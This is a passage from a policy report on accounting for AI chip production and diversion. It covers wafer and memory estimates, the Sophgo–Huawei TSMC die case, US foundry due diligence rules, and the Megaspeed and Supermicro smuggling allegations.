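Making a million such chips requires about 28,600 wafers, assuming 60 dies per wafer, 60 percent good dies and 97 percent good packages. The wafers leave the fab about ten weeks before the finished chips are sold, so Epoch AI assigns most of them to the quarter before the sale. It assumes that HBM and packaging come about eight weeks before the sale.

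TSMC doesn't publish how many wafers it ships, but it does publish the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each generation of its manufacturing process. The leading AI chips of 2025 used the 5 nm and 3 nm generations. In the last quarter of that year, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer, that is 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI also assumes that TSMC has 90 percent of the world's capacity, which brings the world total to 445,000. The same method gives 640,000 wafers at 5 nm, for a total of roughly 1.09 million advanced wafers.

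SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, made its own estimate of TSMC's 3 nm shipments for 2025.

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% |

Epoch AI's figure is higher every time, which suggests a common cause rather than random error. Epoch AI's explanation is that TSMC's average wafer price may have been above $20,000. Over the whole year, the two estimates differ by 93,000 wafers. That is close enough to describe the industry as a whole, but that many wafers could hold millions of AI dies.

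To estimate CoWoS packaging, Epoch AI takes analysts' reports of TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it divides a supplier's memory revenue by that supplier's market share, then compares the result with annual figures such as Micron's estimate of $35 billion for 2025.

Other analysts' estimates are often similar to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google's TPUs in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers, Global Semi Research 80,000, and JP Morgan 96,000, though JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom made for other customers. This agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are not fully independent. For example, Epoch AI takes much of its CoWoS capacity data from the industry site SemiWiki and also compares its market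 shares with SemiWiki's.

The best check on the cost side comes from chips that Nvidia made but couldn't sell. In April 2025 the United States restricted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Companies record inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI divided the write-down by its estimate of the cost of an H20's components. The result was 600,000 to 700,000 chips, in line with separate reports of how many H20s the restrictions had left unsold. A count based on sales alone would have missed these chips, as well as the roughly 700,000 unsold H200s that Reuters reported in Nvidia's stock at the end of 2025.

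### Why memory reveals more than wafers

The four designers used about 90 percent of the world's HBM in 2025 and 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10 percent of the advanced wafers. Most of the advanced wafers become other products, such as phone processors. Apple probably uses more 3 nm wafers than the four designers combined.

This makes a wafer count a poor way to look for undeclared AI chips. If AI chips use a tenth of the wafers, a 1 percent error in the wafer count equals 10 percent of AI chip production. A 1 percent error in the HBM count equals only about 1.1 percent.

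Suppose that in the last quarter of 2025 someone used 1 percent of the world's 1.09 million advanced wafers for undeclared AI chips. At 36 good H100-sized dies per wafer, that would be about 390,000 dies. A public wafer estimate could not reveal them, because Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates differ by more than 1 percent in every quarter. An exact count from TSMC might not reveal them either, if the buyer described them as phone processors.

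The memory would be harder to explain. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM in five 16-gigabyte stacks, so 390,000 chips would need nearly two million stacks. Phone processors don't use HBM. If the memory makers' records showed two million stacks going to a buyer with no declared AI chips, inspectors could start by questioning that buyer.

They would need those records, however, because the public estimate of memory is also too rough. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the two million stacks would cost $310 million to $620 million, only 3 to 6 percent of the quarter's $11.2 billion HBM market. Epoch AI attributes 97 percent of that quarter's HBM to the four US designers, but warns that the figure depends heavily on how it dates Nvidia's inventory. Errors in those assumptions could easily produce a discrepancy of a few percent.

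Public data can reveal larger movements. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI couldn't attribute 36 percent of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, to any of the four designers. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect at the end of December. In the next quarter the unattributed share fell to 15 percent, or about $940 million. The timing is consistent with stockpiling, but the unattributed share also includes purchases by other designers, stock held by suppliers, and mistakes in the model.

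The packaging estimate is also weak because it measures capacity rather than output. The four designers' share of CoWoS capacity fell from 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 83 percent in the second, as TSMC added equipment. Some of the remaining 17 percent was probably idle, and some went to other customers. An outside observer can't distinguish an idle packaging line from one working on undeclared chips.

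A complete memory count would also miss any HBM that suppliers sold before it began, so somebody with an older stockpile could build chips without buying any counted HBM.

### From the factory to an owner and a building

Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's account, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to specific companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the buyers. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

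Epoch AI divides its estimate of total sales among the large buyers, using their financial disclosures, their capital spending, analysts' reports and what it knows about the biggest data centers. Nobody has matched individual chips to their owners. The estimate for Google's TPUs ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

The method works as well as it does because a few companies buy most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. They are listed companies that publish their spending and readily announce new data centers. A buyer who wants to hide chips would do neither, and would most likely be among the unknown owners. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the capacity, excluding chips smuggled into China, which it estimates separately.

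Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder than counting the chips. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that house about 15 percent of the total, or some 3 million H100-equivalents. It looked only for large sites, so a government with more staff and better satellites could presumably find many more.

In the earlier formula for unaccounted chips, U = P − L, P is about 20.2 million H100-equivalents and L is at most 3 million, so U is about 17 million. If chips with a known owner but no known location counted as accounted for, and the Chinese chips still counted as unknown, U would be about 4.5 million. Most of the 17 million are probably in ordinary data centers belonging to well-known companies. But an inspector would still have to confirm that, because an agreement that forbids even 100,000 hidden H100s could not rely on an assumption.

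Error in P also matters. If the true total is 5 percent higher than the estimate, the ledger omits another million H100-equivalents and does not count them as missing.

### Following the chips through customs

Customs records can at least help identify which country AI chips went to. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a database that combines customs records with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips have ended up. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

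The Chinese share is about twice the 5 percent in the ownership data. The ownership figure is for the end of 2025 and counts chips by the owner's nationality, while the import figure came out ten months later and counts chips by where they arrived, so the difference should not be read as a measure of smuggling.

Two countries' records of the same trade can disagree even more than China's and Malaysia's do. China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Much of the gap is due to different definitions. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan lists it as an export to Malaysia and China lists it as an import from Taiwan.

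Trade statistics also put AI servers and ordinary servers under the same code. Nanos and colleagues try to separate them by price. Machines shipped from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too high for ordinary servers. This is good evidence that the shipments contained AI chips, but it doesn't establish how many.

Shipments with the same customs entry can contain different numbers of chips. Suppose an entry lists 1,000 machines worth $280 million and counts a rack as one machine. The shipment could be 1,000 servers at $280,000 each, with eight H100s per server, for a total of 8,000 chips. It could also be 80 Blackwell racks at $3.3 million each and 920 ordinary servers at about $17,000 each, for a total of 5,760 chips, each faster than an H100.

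An import record also doesn't show whether the chips stayed in the country. Nanos and colleagues believe the United States is the largest source of chips re-exported to China. If they are right, some of the chips imported into the United States have since left.

### What the factories' own records would add

Confidential records would replace many of Epoch AI's assumptions with counts.

| Quantity | What Epoch AI has to assume | Record that could replace it |
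|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | A price of $17,000 to $22,000 each | TSMC's shipments to each customer |
| Good dies per wafer | Typically 50 to 85 percent | TSMC's test results |
| Nvidia's unfinished chips that have reached packaging | 55 to 82 percent | The packaging plants' work records |
| AI chips in AMD's inventory | 15 to 70 percent of its value | AMD's stock records |
| HBM sold each quarter | Analysts' estimates of market share | The three memory makers' shipments |

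Some of these ranges are wide enough that many chips could go uncounted. AMD held $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026, of which between $375 million and $1.75 billion was AI chips, depending on the assumption. AMD knows the real figure. Google's and Amazon's inventories are even harder for outsiders to estimate, because their manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips, which don't appear in either company's accounts. Epoch AI makes no inventory adjustment for either company and thinks it probably underestimates their use of components as a result.

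Factory records would also show new chips sooner. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation of chips, called Rubin, by the fall of 2026, but Epoch AI notes that the latest accounts, for the quarter that ended in July, contained no Rubin sales, so a model based on revenue couldn't yet count them. TSMC would have recorded the dies in those chips months earlier, when the wafers left the fab.

Records of individual orders would also let an inspector match dies, packages and memory for each customer. The 390,000 hidden dies in the example come from 1 percent of the world's wafers, but they would be most or all of a single customer's order.

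These records would improve the estimate of P far more than the estimate of L. TSMC, the memory makers and the chip designers could supply a nearly exact count of production and identify the first buyer of each chip. Server makers and distributors could then identify the owners of many of the chips that Epoch AI couldn't assign to a large company or to China. They could also supply delivery addresses for many of the chips with no known building. An inspector would have to visit each address to check whether the chips are still there.

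## Huawei's dies made at TSMC under another firm's name

TSMC can use its records to identify the first buyer of every die it makes, if the buyer has told it the truth. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made between two and three million dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The dies turned up in AI processors sold by Huawei, which US rules barred TSMC from supplying. TSMC would have known almost exactly how many dies it had made, but its records listed the customer as Sophgo instead of Huawei.

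### From the order to the teardown

Huawei's AI processors are called Ascend. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, TSMC made the main die of the first model, the Ascend 910, from 2019 until September 2020, when American export restrictions ended the arrangement. Huawei then redesigned the die so that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, could produce it.

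TSMC began making Ascend dies again in 2023, this time for Sophgo. It produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers for the company, according to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. The chairman describes Sophgo as a front company for Huawei that ordered the dies as if they were for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei.

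Sophgo denies this. In October 2024 it said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and had sent TSMC a report to prove it. But two people quoted in The Star's *TSMC could face US$1bil or more fine from US probe, sources say* (2025) said the die TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B, and Sophgo did not explain the match in its statement.

The match became known because TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a 910B in October 2024 and found a die made by TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC told the Commerce Department. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and the United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025, as TelecomLead reports. TSMC maintains that it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

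The Commerce Department also investigated TSMC. In April 2025, Reuters reported that the fine could be $1 billion or more. US rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions, according to Taiwan News, so $500 million in transactions could bring a $1 billion fine. Taiwan's economy minister had received no official notice of a fine at that point. In August 2026, 22 months after the teardown, the House committee still called the penalty "potential" in its letter.

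### Two million dies or three

The lower estimate comes from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. The higher estimate, more than 2.9 million, comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), by SemiAnalysis, which does its own tracking of Huawei's production. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated nearly three million, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* gives a figure of over three million, but that covers everything TSMC made for Chinese firms' AI work, some of it legal.

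"More than 2 million" and "more than 2.9 million" can both be true. The officials may have known only a minimum, or may have been quoting a figure from early in the investigation.

The $500 million Sophgo spent on wafers is consistent with either 2 million or 2.9 million dies. If a wafer cost $10,000, Sophgo bought 50,000 of them. Two million dies would then require 40 good dies per wafer and 2.9 million would require 58, both plausible for a large die. The $500 million figure also comes from SemiAnalysis, so it can't independently confirm SemiAnalysis's die count.

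Huawei's processor shipments aren't enough to work out how many dies TSMC made for it, because SMIC made some of the dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the newer 910C. A 910C combines two dies, according to CSIS, so the two years' shipments would use at least 2 million dies, plus any spoiled in packaging.

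The estimates differ by about 900,000 dies, enough for 450,000 910Cs. CSIS's industry sources said about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave some 340,000. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has put the 910C at 60 percent of an H100's performance, so the disputed dies could amount to roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. TSMC could resolve the dispute by publishing how many of the dies it made.

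### What a teardown can establish

In a teardown, technicians open the package, photograph the die and compare its layout and dimensions with those of known manufacturing processes. This can identify the factory even when the label on the package is false. If the die also carries a readable identifier of the kind Cankaya describes, the factory can use it to trace the die to its production lot and order.

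Teardowns work well when the diverted dies are common. Five teardowns of randomly chosen Ascends would miss the TSMC dies only about 3 percent of the time if half of the chips on sale contained them, but 95 percent of the time if one in a hundred did. Somebody also has to obtain the chips. Huawei sells Ascends to other companies, so TechInsights could get one, but a government that put diverted dies only in its own secret data centers would leave none on the market to take apart.

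Even after a successful teardown, people can disagree about what was found. Tom's Hardware objected that CSIS had confused Huawei's dies, and that TSMC had made only the die of the original Ascend 910 and had no part in the 910B or 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights opened several 910Cs in October 2025 and concluded that TSMC had made their dies. So Tom's Hardware was wrong at least about those 910Cs. The later teardowns also fit the view of Patel and colleagues that Huawei had stockpiled TSMC dies (a "die bank") and was still using them a year after deliveries stopped.

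### A good count with the wrong names in it

Production accounting can be wrong about how many dies exist, or about what they are and who has them. The methods in Baker's scheme, such as comparing purchased materials with output, are good at finding errors in quantity. They would have found nothing at TSMC in 2023 because nobody was hiding wafers.

The paperwork listed an owner and location for all 2.9 million of Sophgo's dies, so an inspector who accepted it would have concluded that none were missing.

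The paperwork must have been wrong about the product as well as the customer. Since October 2022 the United States had required a license to send any chip above a certain performance to China, whoever the buyer was. TSMC could legally fill Sophgo's order without a license only if the chip was below that limit. According to the House committee's letter, before 2025 a front company could get around this rule simply by lying to the fab about a chip's specifications and final user.

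Under an agreement that capped China's total computing capacity, the false customer name would have mattered little, since Sophgo and Huawei are both Chinese and their dies would count toward the same national total. The false product description would have mattered a lot, because if TSMC records a die as part of a video processor, the die isn't counted as an AI chip, and China's recorded total leaves out every chip Huawei builds from those dies. An agreement that restricted particular companies would also need the customer's name to be correct.

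### What the fab could have checked

A fab prints the customer's design on the wafer, so it has a good deal of evidence about what it is making.

| Check | What the fab has | Why it could miss an Ascend die |
|---|---|---|
| Die size | The exact dimensions | Server processors and network switches can be as large |
| Transistor count | A good estimate, from the die's area and the process | The customer can stay below the limit and join several dies later |
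| Comparison with known designs | The designs of its past customers | A new design has no match until somebody obtains the competing product |
| Memory interface | The circuits on the die that connect to HBM | Somebody has to look for them, and the contract may forbid it |

Under U.S. guidance from October 2023, an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM was already a red flag that the fab had to investigate before shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limit, and that the guidance did not help with those. For example, if a process fits 70 million transistors on a square millimeter, a 600-square-millimeter die has about 42 billion. An order for that die would not have raised a red flag, even though two such dies in one package have 84 billion.

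The bureau also had doubts about examining designs. Contracts can prohibit a fab from analyzing a customer's confidential files, and even with the files, a chip's speed can be hard to work out. But a fab doesn't need to know a die's speed to notice that it resembles another customer's. If Tom's Hardware is right that Sophgo ordered the original Ascend 910 die, TSMC had made the same die for Huawei three years earlier, and checking the design against its own archive should have revealed the match before it made the first wafer. If Sophgo ordered Huawei's redesigned die, TSMC would have needed a 910B to compare it with, as TechInsights did.

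The memory interface is probably the most useful clue, because few products other than AI chips use HBM and the connecting circuits occupy a recognizable part of the die. Those circuits would have given TSMC a reason to ask Sophgo what the chip was for, and perhaps who was supplying the memory, though they would not have identified Huawei.

### The foundry due diligence rule

In January 2025 the bureau reversed the burden of proof. Under its foundry due diligence rule, a fab must presume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometer or finer process is a restricted AI chip designed for data centers. The fab needs a US license to ship the chip unless it overcomes that presumption. The bureau chose the manufacturing process as the starting point because the fab can verify it immediately, without relying on the customer.

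The rule provided three ways to overcome the presumption.

| Who vouches for the chip | What they have to state |
|---|---|
| A designer that the bureau has approved, or one that qualifies as "authorized" | That the chip is below the performance limit |
| The fab, if the chip is packaged outside China and similar destinations | That the finished chip is below the transistor limit |
| A packaging company that the bureau has approved | That the finished chip is below the transistor limit |

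The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. It applies to the finished chip, so a customer can't avoid it by ordering two dies of 20 billion transistors each and joining them. The limit rises to as much as 40 billion for chips without HBM, depending on the year of export, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, whose lead writer, Fang-Wei Lin, is a former TSMC lawyer.

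The approved designers include Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and neither it nor its ultimate parent may be Chinese. It must also give the fab information about itself. The fab runs know-your-customer checks, like those a bank runs on a new client, and sends quarterly reports on authorized designers to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From April 2026, a designer would have kept it for only 180 days after applying for full approval, but the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to the end of December 2026, partly to give the bureau more time to process applications.

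This rule is the closest thing to working production accounting for AI chips, though it covers only part of what a treaty would need. The reports concentrate on newer and less familiar customers because the bureau wants to catch front companies. A treaty would also need the number of chips made for Nvidia and the other approved designers, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing capacity. The rule also stops applying once a chip leaves the fab or the packaging plant, so it doesn't establish who has the chip a year later.

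Sophgo could not have qualified as a designer under this rule because it is Chinese, so it would have needed TSMC or an approved packaging company to certify the finished chip's transistor count. A more careful front company could have registered in Taiwan or Europe, hidden its owners and applied for authorized status.

### How well the fabs have complied

The House committee wrote in its letter that, to its knowledge, TSMC and other fabs have followed the rule since it took effect. CSIS mentions reports that TSMC went further and stopped shipping orders to Chinese plants for packaging, even when the packaging company was approved. Neither the committee nor CSIS had audited TSMC's orders.

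Patel and colleagues are less confident. In September 2025 they wrote that they believed Huawei was still using shell companies to buy from TSMC, including network switches and a data center processor made on TSMC's 5-nanometer process, which is more advanced than the one used for the Ascend dies. Some of those chips may predate the rule. TSMC could also have followed the rule and still supplied Huawei. A network switch with fewer than 30 billion transistors would pass the technical test, leaving only TSMC's ability to recognize a front company as protection.

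For a time, the fabs could also reasonably have wondered whether the rule still applied. The worldwide license requirement behind it first appeared in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce that regulation. The committee's chairman worried that a fab might conclude that it could again ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. In June 2026 Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that front companies could still order custom chips from TSMC, and two senators asked the bureau to act, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). Nobody has reported a second case like Sophgo's from this period, though few people outside the fabs could have found one.

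### The tightening of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the bureau removed two of the three ways to overcome the presumption for many designers. The change applies if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or certain other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. South Korea's Electronic Times explains that these designers can no longer rely on a transistor count from the fab or from any of the 24 approved packaging companies. They have to qualify as approved or authorized designers, which Chinese firms can't do, or obtain a license.

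The Electronic Times describes the scheme that the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop. A Chinese company sets up a subsidiary in Southeast Asia, which has a Korean or Taiwanese fab make dies with too few transistors to need a license. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau says it aims to oversee companies that use chip production in third countries. The same document formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule.

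Within days, TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer had a US license, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers would generally have to use 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process until then, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements. Publicly, TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules as applicable. Samsung reportedly also suspended some shipments.

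TSMC's new instructions also address the mistake it made with Sophgo. Staff must look more closely at where a customer operates, who its parent company and main shareholders are, which company will package the chips and what shipping route they will take. These checks extend to orders placed through subsidiaries and middlemen in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. They matter because a designer with a genuine-looking European owner can still use all three routes. Although the bureau has made it harder to lie about a chip, it still depends on the fab to discover lies about ownership.

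### The industry's objections

Chip companies complain that the rule covers far more than AI chips. Phones, televisions and cars also use chips made on 16- and 14-nanometer processes, which are about a decade old. Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the November changes threaten supplies of these chips too. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US industry, raised a similar objection to the original rule and asked for several exemptions.

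The association wanted the bureau to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, a third of the basic limit. On its own this would be risky, because a customer could join four such dies into a chip of nearly 40 billion. The association anticipated this and offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or similar capabilities, such as a direct connection between dies. With that condition the proposal seems sensible, since it would avoid a lot of paperwork on chips that nobody is likely to use for AI training.

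The association's request about prototypes is harder to judge. Fabs often put several customers' trial designs on one wafer, and the association suggested allowing each user up to 600 unpackaged dies or 10 wafers per production run. That is negligible compared with the millions of dies Huawei obtained, but 600 Ascend dies would make 300 910Cs, or about 180 H100-equivalents, and the limit in MIRI's draft treaty is 16. The association argues that prototype dies have too few transistors to be dangerous. An exemption could require this by setting a maximum die size.

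The association also asked the bureau not to count dummy transistors, which do no computing and only keep the wafer's surface flat during manufacturing. A chip with 28 billion working transistors and 4 billion dummies, for example, would exceed the 30 billion limit only if the dummies counted. Excluding them would be fairer to the designer, but the fab would then have to examine the design or trust the customer's figure. An estimate based on the die's area is cruder but much harder to falsify.

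The most practical objection is about timing. When the fab relied on an approved packaging company, that company had to vouch for the finished chip before the fab sent it the wafer. The association pointed out that the company could vouch only for the planned package, because the finished chip didn't exist yet. A customer could change the plan afterward. The obvious remedy for production accounting is a second report from the packaging plant once the chips are finished, which the fab could compare with the first.

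### When inspectors in China would have helped

Access to Chinese data centers would probably not have exposed the scheme much sooner. Inspectors could have recognized a TSMC die in an Ascend chip only after Huawei had packaged, sold and delivered the chip. By then TechInsights could in principle have bought one too. But inspectors would have had a larger sample, and they could have examined chips that never went on sale.

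Access to Sophgo would have been more useful. Soon after the first delivery in 2023, inspectors with TSMC's list could have picked 50 dies at random and asked to see them, as in Shavit's test of the chip directory. Sophgo would have had to show them the dies or explain which products they had gone into. If it had already passed the dies to Huawei, it would have had to borrow them back, which would have been impossible once Huawei had built them into processors. The inspection would have needed China's consent because Sophgo is in China. Comparing the design at TSMC would have needed only the cooperation of TSMC and Taiwan, and could have stopped the order before production began.

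Inspectors in China could have achieved the most after the teardown. Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. Even if half of them had two dies and a quarter of all packages failed, Huawei would have used only about a million dies that year. Of the 2.9 million dies that SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei received, up to 1.9 million may still have been in storage at the end of 2024. TSMC had stopped shipping by then, but nobody outside China could reach the dies it had already delivered. Patel and colleagues expected them to last until about the middle of 2026. Until they ran out, inspectors with access to Huawei's warehouses and packaging plants could have sealed the remaining dies, using TSMC's production total to work out how many to look for.

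## Chips missing after the first sale: Megaspeed and Supermicro

TSMC's records had the wrong customer for Huawei's dies, but even a correct record can go out of date, because chips can leave the buyer's data center without anyone telling the factory. US authorities suspect that this happened at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that imports Nvidia GPUs into Malaysia and Indonesia and rents out their computing capacity. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*).

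### 136,000 GPUs imported, 86,000 found

Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). In late 2025 Bloomberg traced the company's purchases through Malaysian and Indonesian customs records and found at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, imported since 2023. More than half were Blackwells, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's findings.

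Nvidia's own staff visited the data centers and cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to Bloomberg, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). They saw only a few thousand Blackwells. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, or 37 percent of the imports.

The gap appeared only when Bloomberg compared the import records with the count of GPUs in the data centers. Taken separately, the imports were consistent with a company building large data centers, and the catalog of 86,000 GPUs would have looked like the result of a thorough inspection. The count required access to data centers in Southeast Asia but not in China.

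If all 50,000 have since moved to China, the ceiling on China's holdings calculated from the ledger in the first section would be 50,000 chips too low. Epoch AI assumes that about 80 percent of the missing chips are B200s, a Blackwell model, and converts the 50,000 into roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents.

Some of the missing chips may have been in a warehouse during Nvidia's visits, or may have arrived afterward, since one batch of Blackwells came in only a month before Bloomberg's report. But most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months, so late deliveries are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia said at the time it had found no evidence of diversion.

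### What the inspections and investigations have found

A year later, Nvidia described its dealings with Megaspeed less favorably. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted equipment inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). A seller can stop supplying a customer that refuses inspections, but it has less influence over chips the customer already has.

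Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cutoff, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. A customer on Nvidia's "no sell" list may still be able to buy from a distributor. In late November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its suppliers to halt all server shipments while it rechecked export compliance, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks*.

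In November 2026, a GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, was reported at a site in Shanghai linked to Megaspeed. Its manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia under license in late 2025 as a sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how it got to Shanghai. Even if the report is right, one rack is little evidence about the other 50,000 GPUs.

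Three governments have looked into Megaspeed. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and its agents made an on-site check with Singaporean police in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry has made verification visits to data centers rented by Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate but denies having cleared the company, according to Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026). The allegation of diversion remains unproven, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

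In February 2025, Singapore opened its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases. It does not enforce other states' unilateral export controls, as Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) explains in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*. Police found too little evidence of false declarations by Megaspeed's former chief executive, but they are still investigating the company and six other people. They asked for information about the American server maker Supermicro in 2025 and received little, according to Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*. Singapore therefore lacked enough information about the seller, even though it had the power to question the buyer. A treaty could require its members to exchange such information, but Singapore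 would have to join it.

### Servers that were only replicas

The largest criminal case so far involves Supermicro. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw (a co-founder of the company), Ruei-Tsang Chang (a manager in its Taiwan office) and Ting-Wei Sun (a contractor) with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) summarizes the indictment. The indictment alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that most of what it ordered at the defendants' direction went on to China. It gives a dollar figure for the diverted servers only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly reached China.

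Prosecutors also allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to deceive Supermicro's auditors, and later used some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. If this is true, inspections, like sales records, may be unreliable. A count of the chips at Megaspeed revealed a shortfall, but replicas can hide one by making the count match the paperwork.

Inspectors therefore can't rely on labels. They could choose a few servers, switch them on and run a calculation that only a real AI chip could finish quickly. They could also open some of the servers and read the die identifiers, which are much harder to copy than a sticker. Both checks take longer than counting boxes, and the owner has to allow them.

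In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

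Supermicro is not a defendant, as the company pointed out when prosecutors announced the charges (CRN, *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*). Two members of its board began an independent investigation (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest*). In August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators.

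### Estimating what nobody caught

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing capacity smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. One method started from known diversions and the other from sellers inside China. For the first, Epoch AI collected the public allegations.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro case | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
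| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| **Total** | **157,000** | **282,000** |

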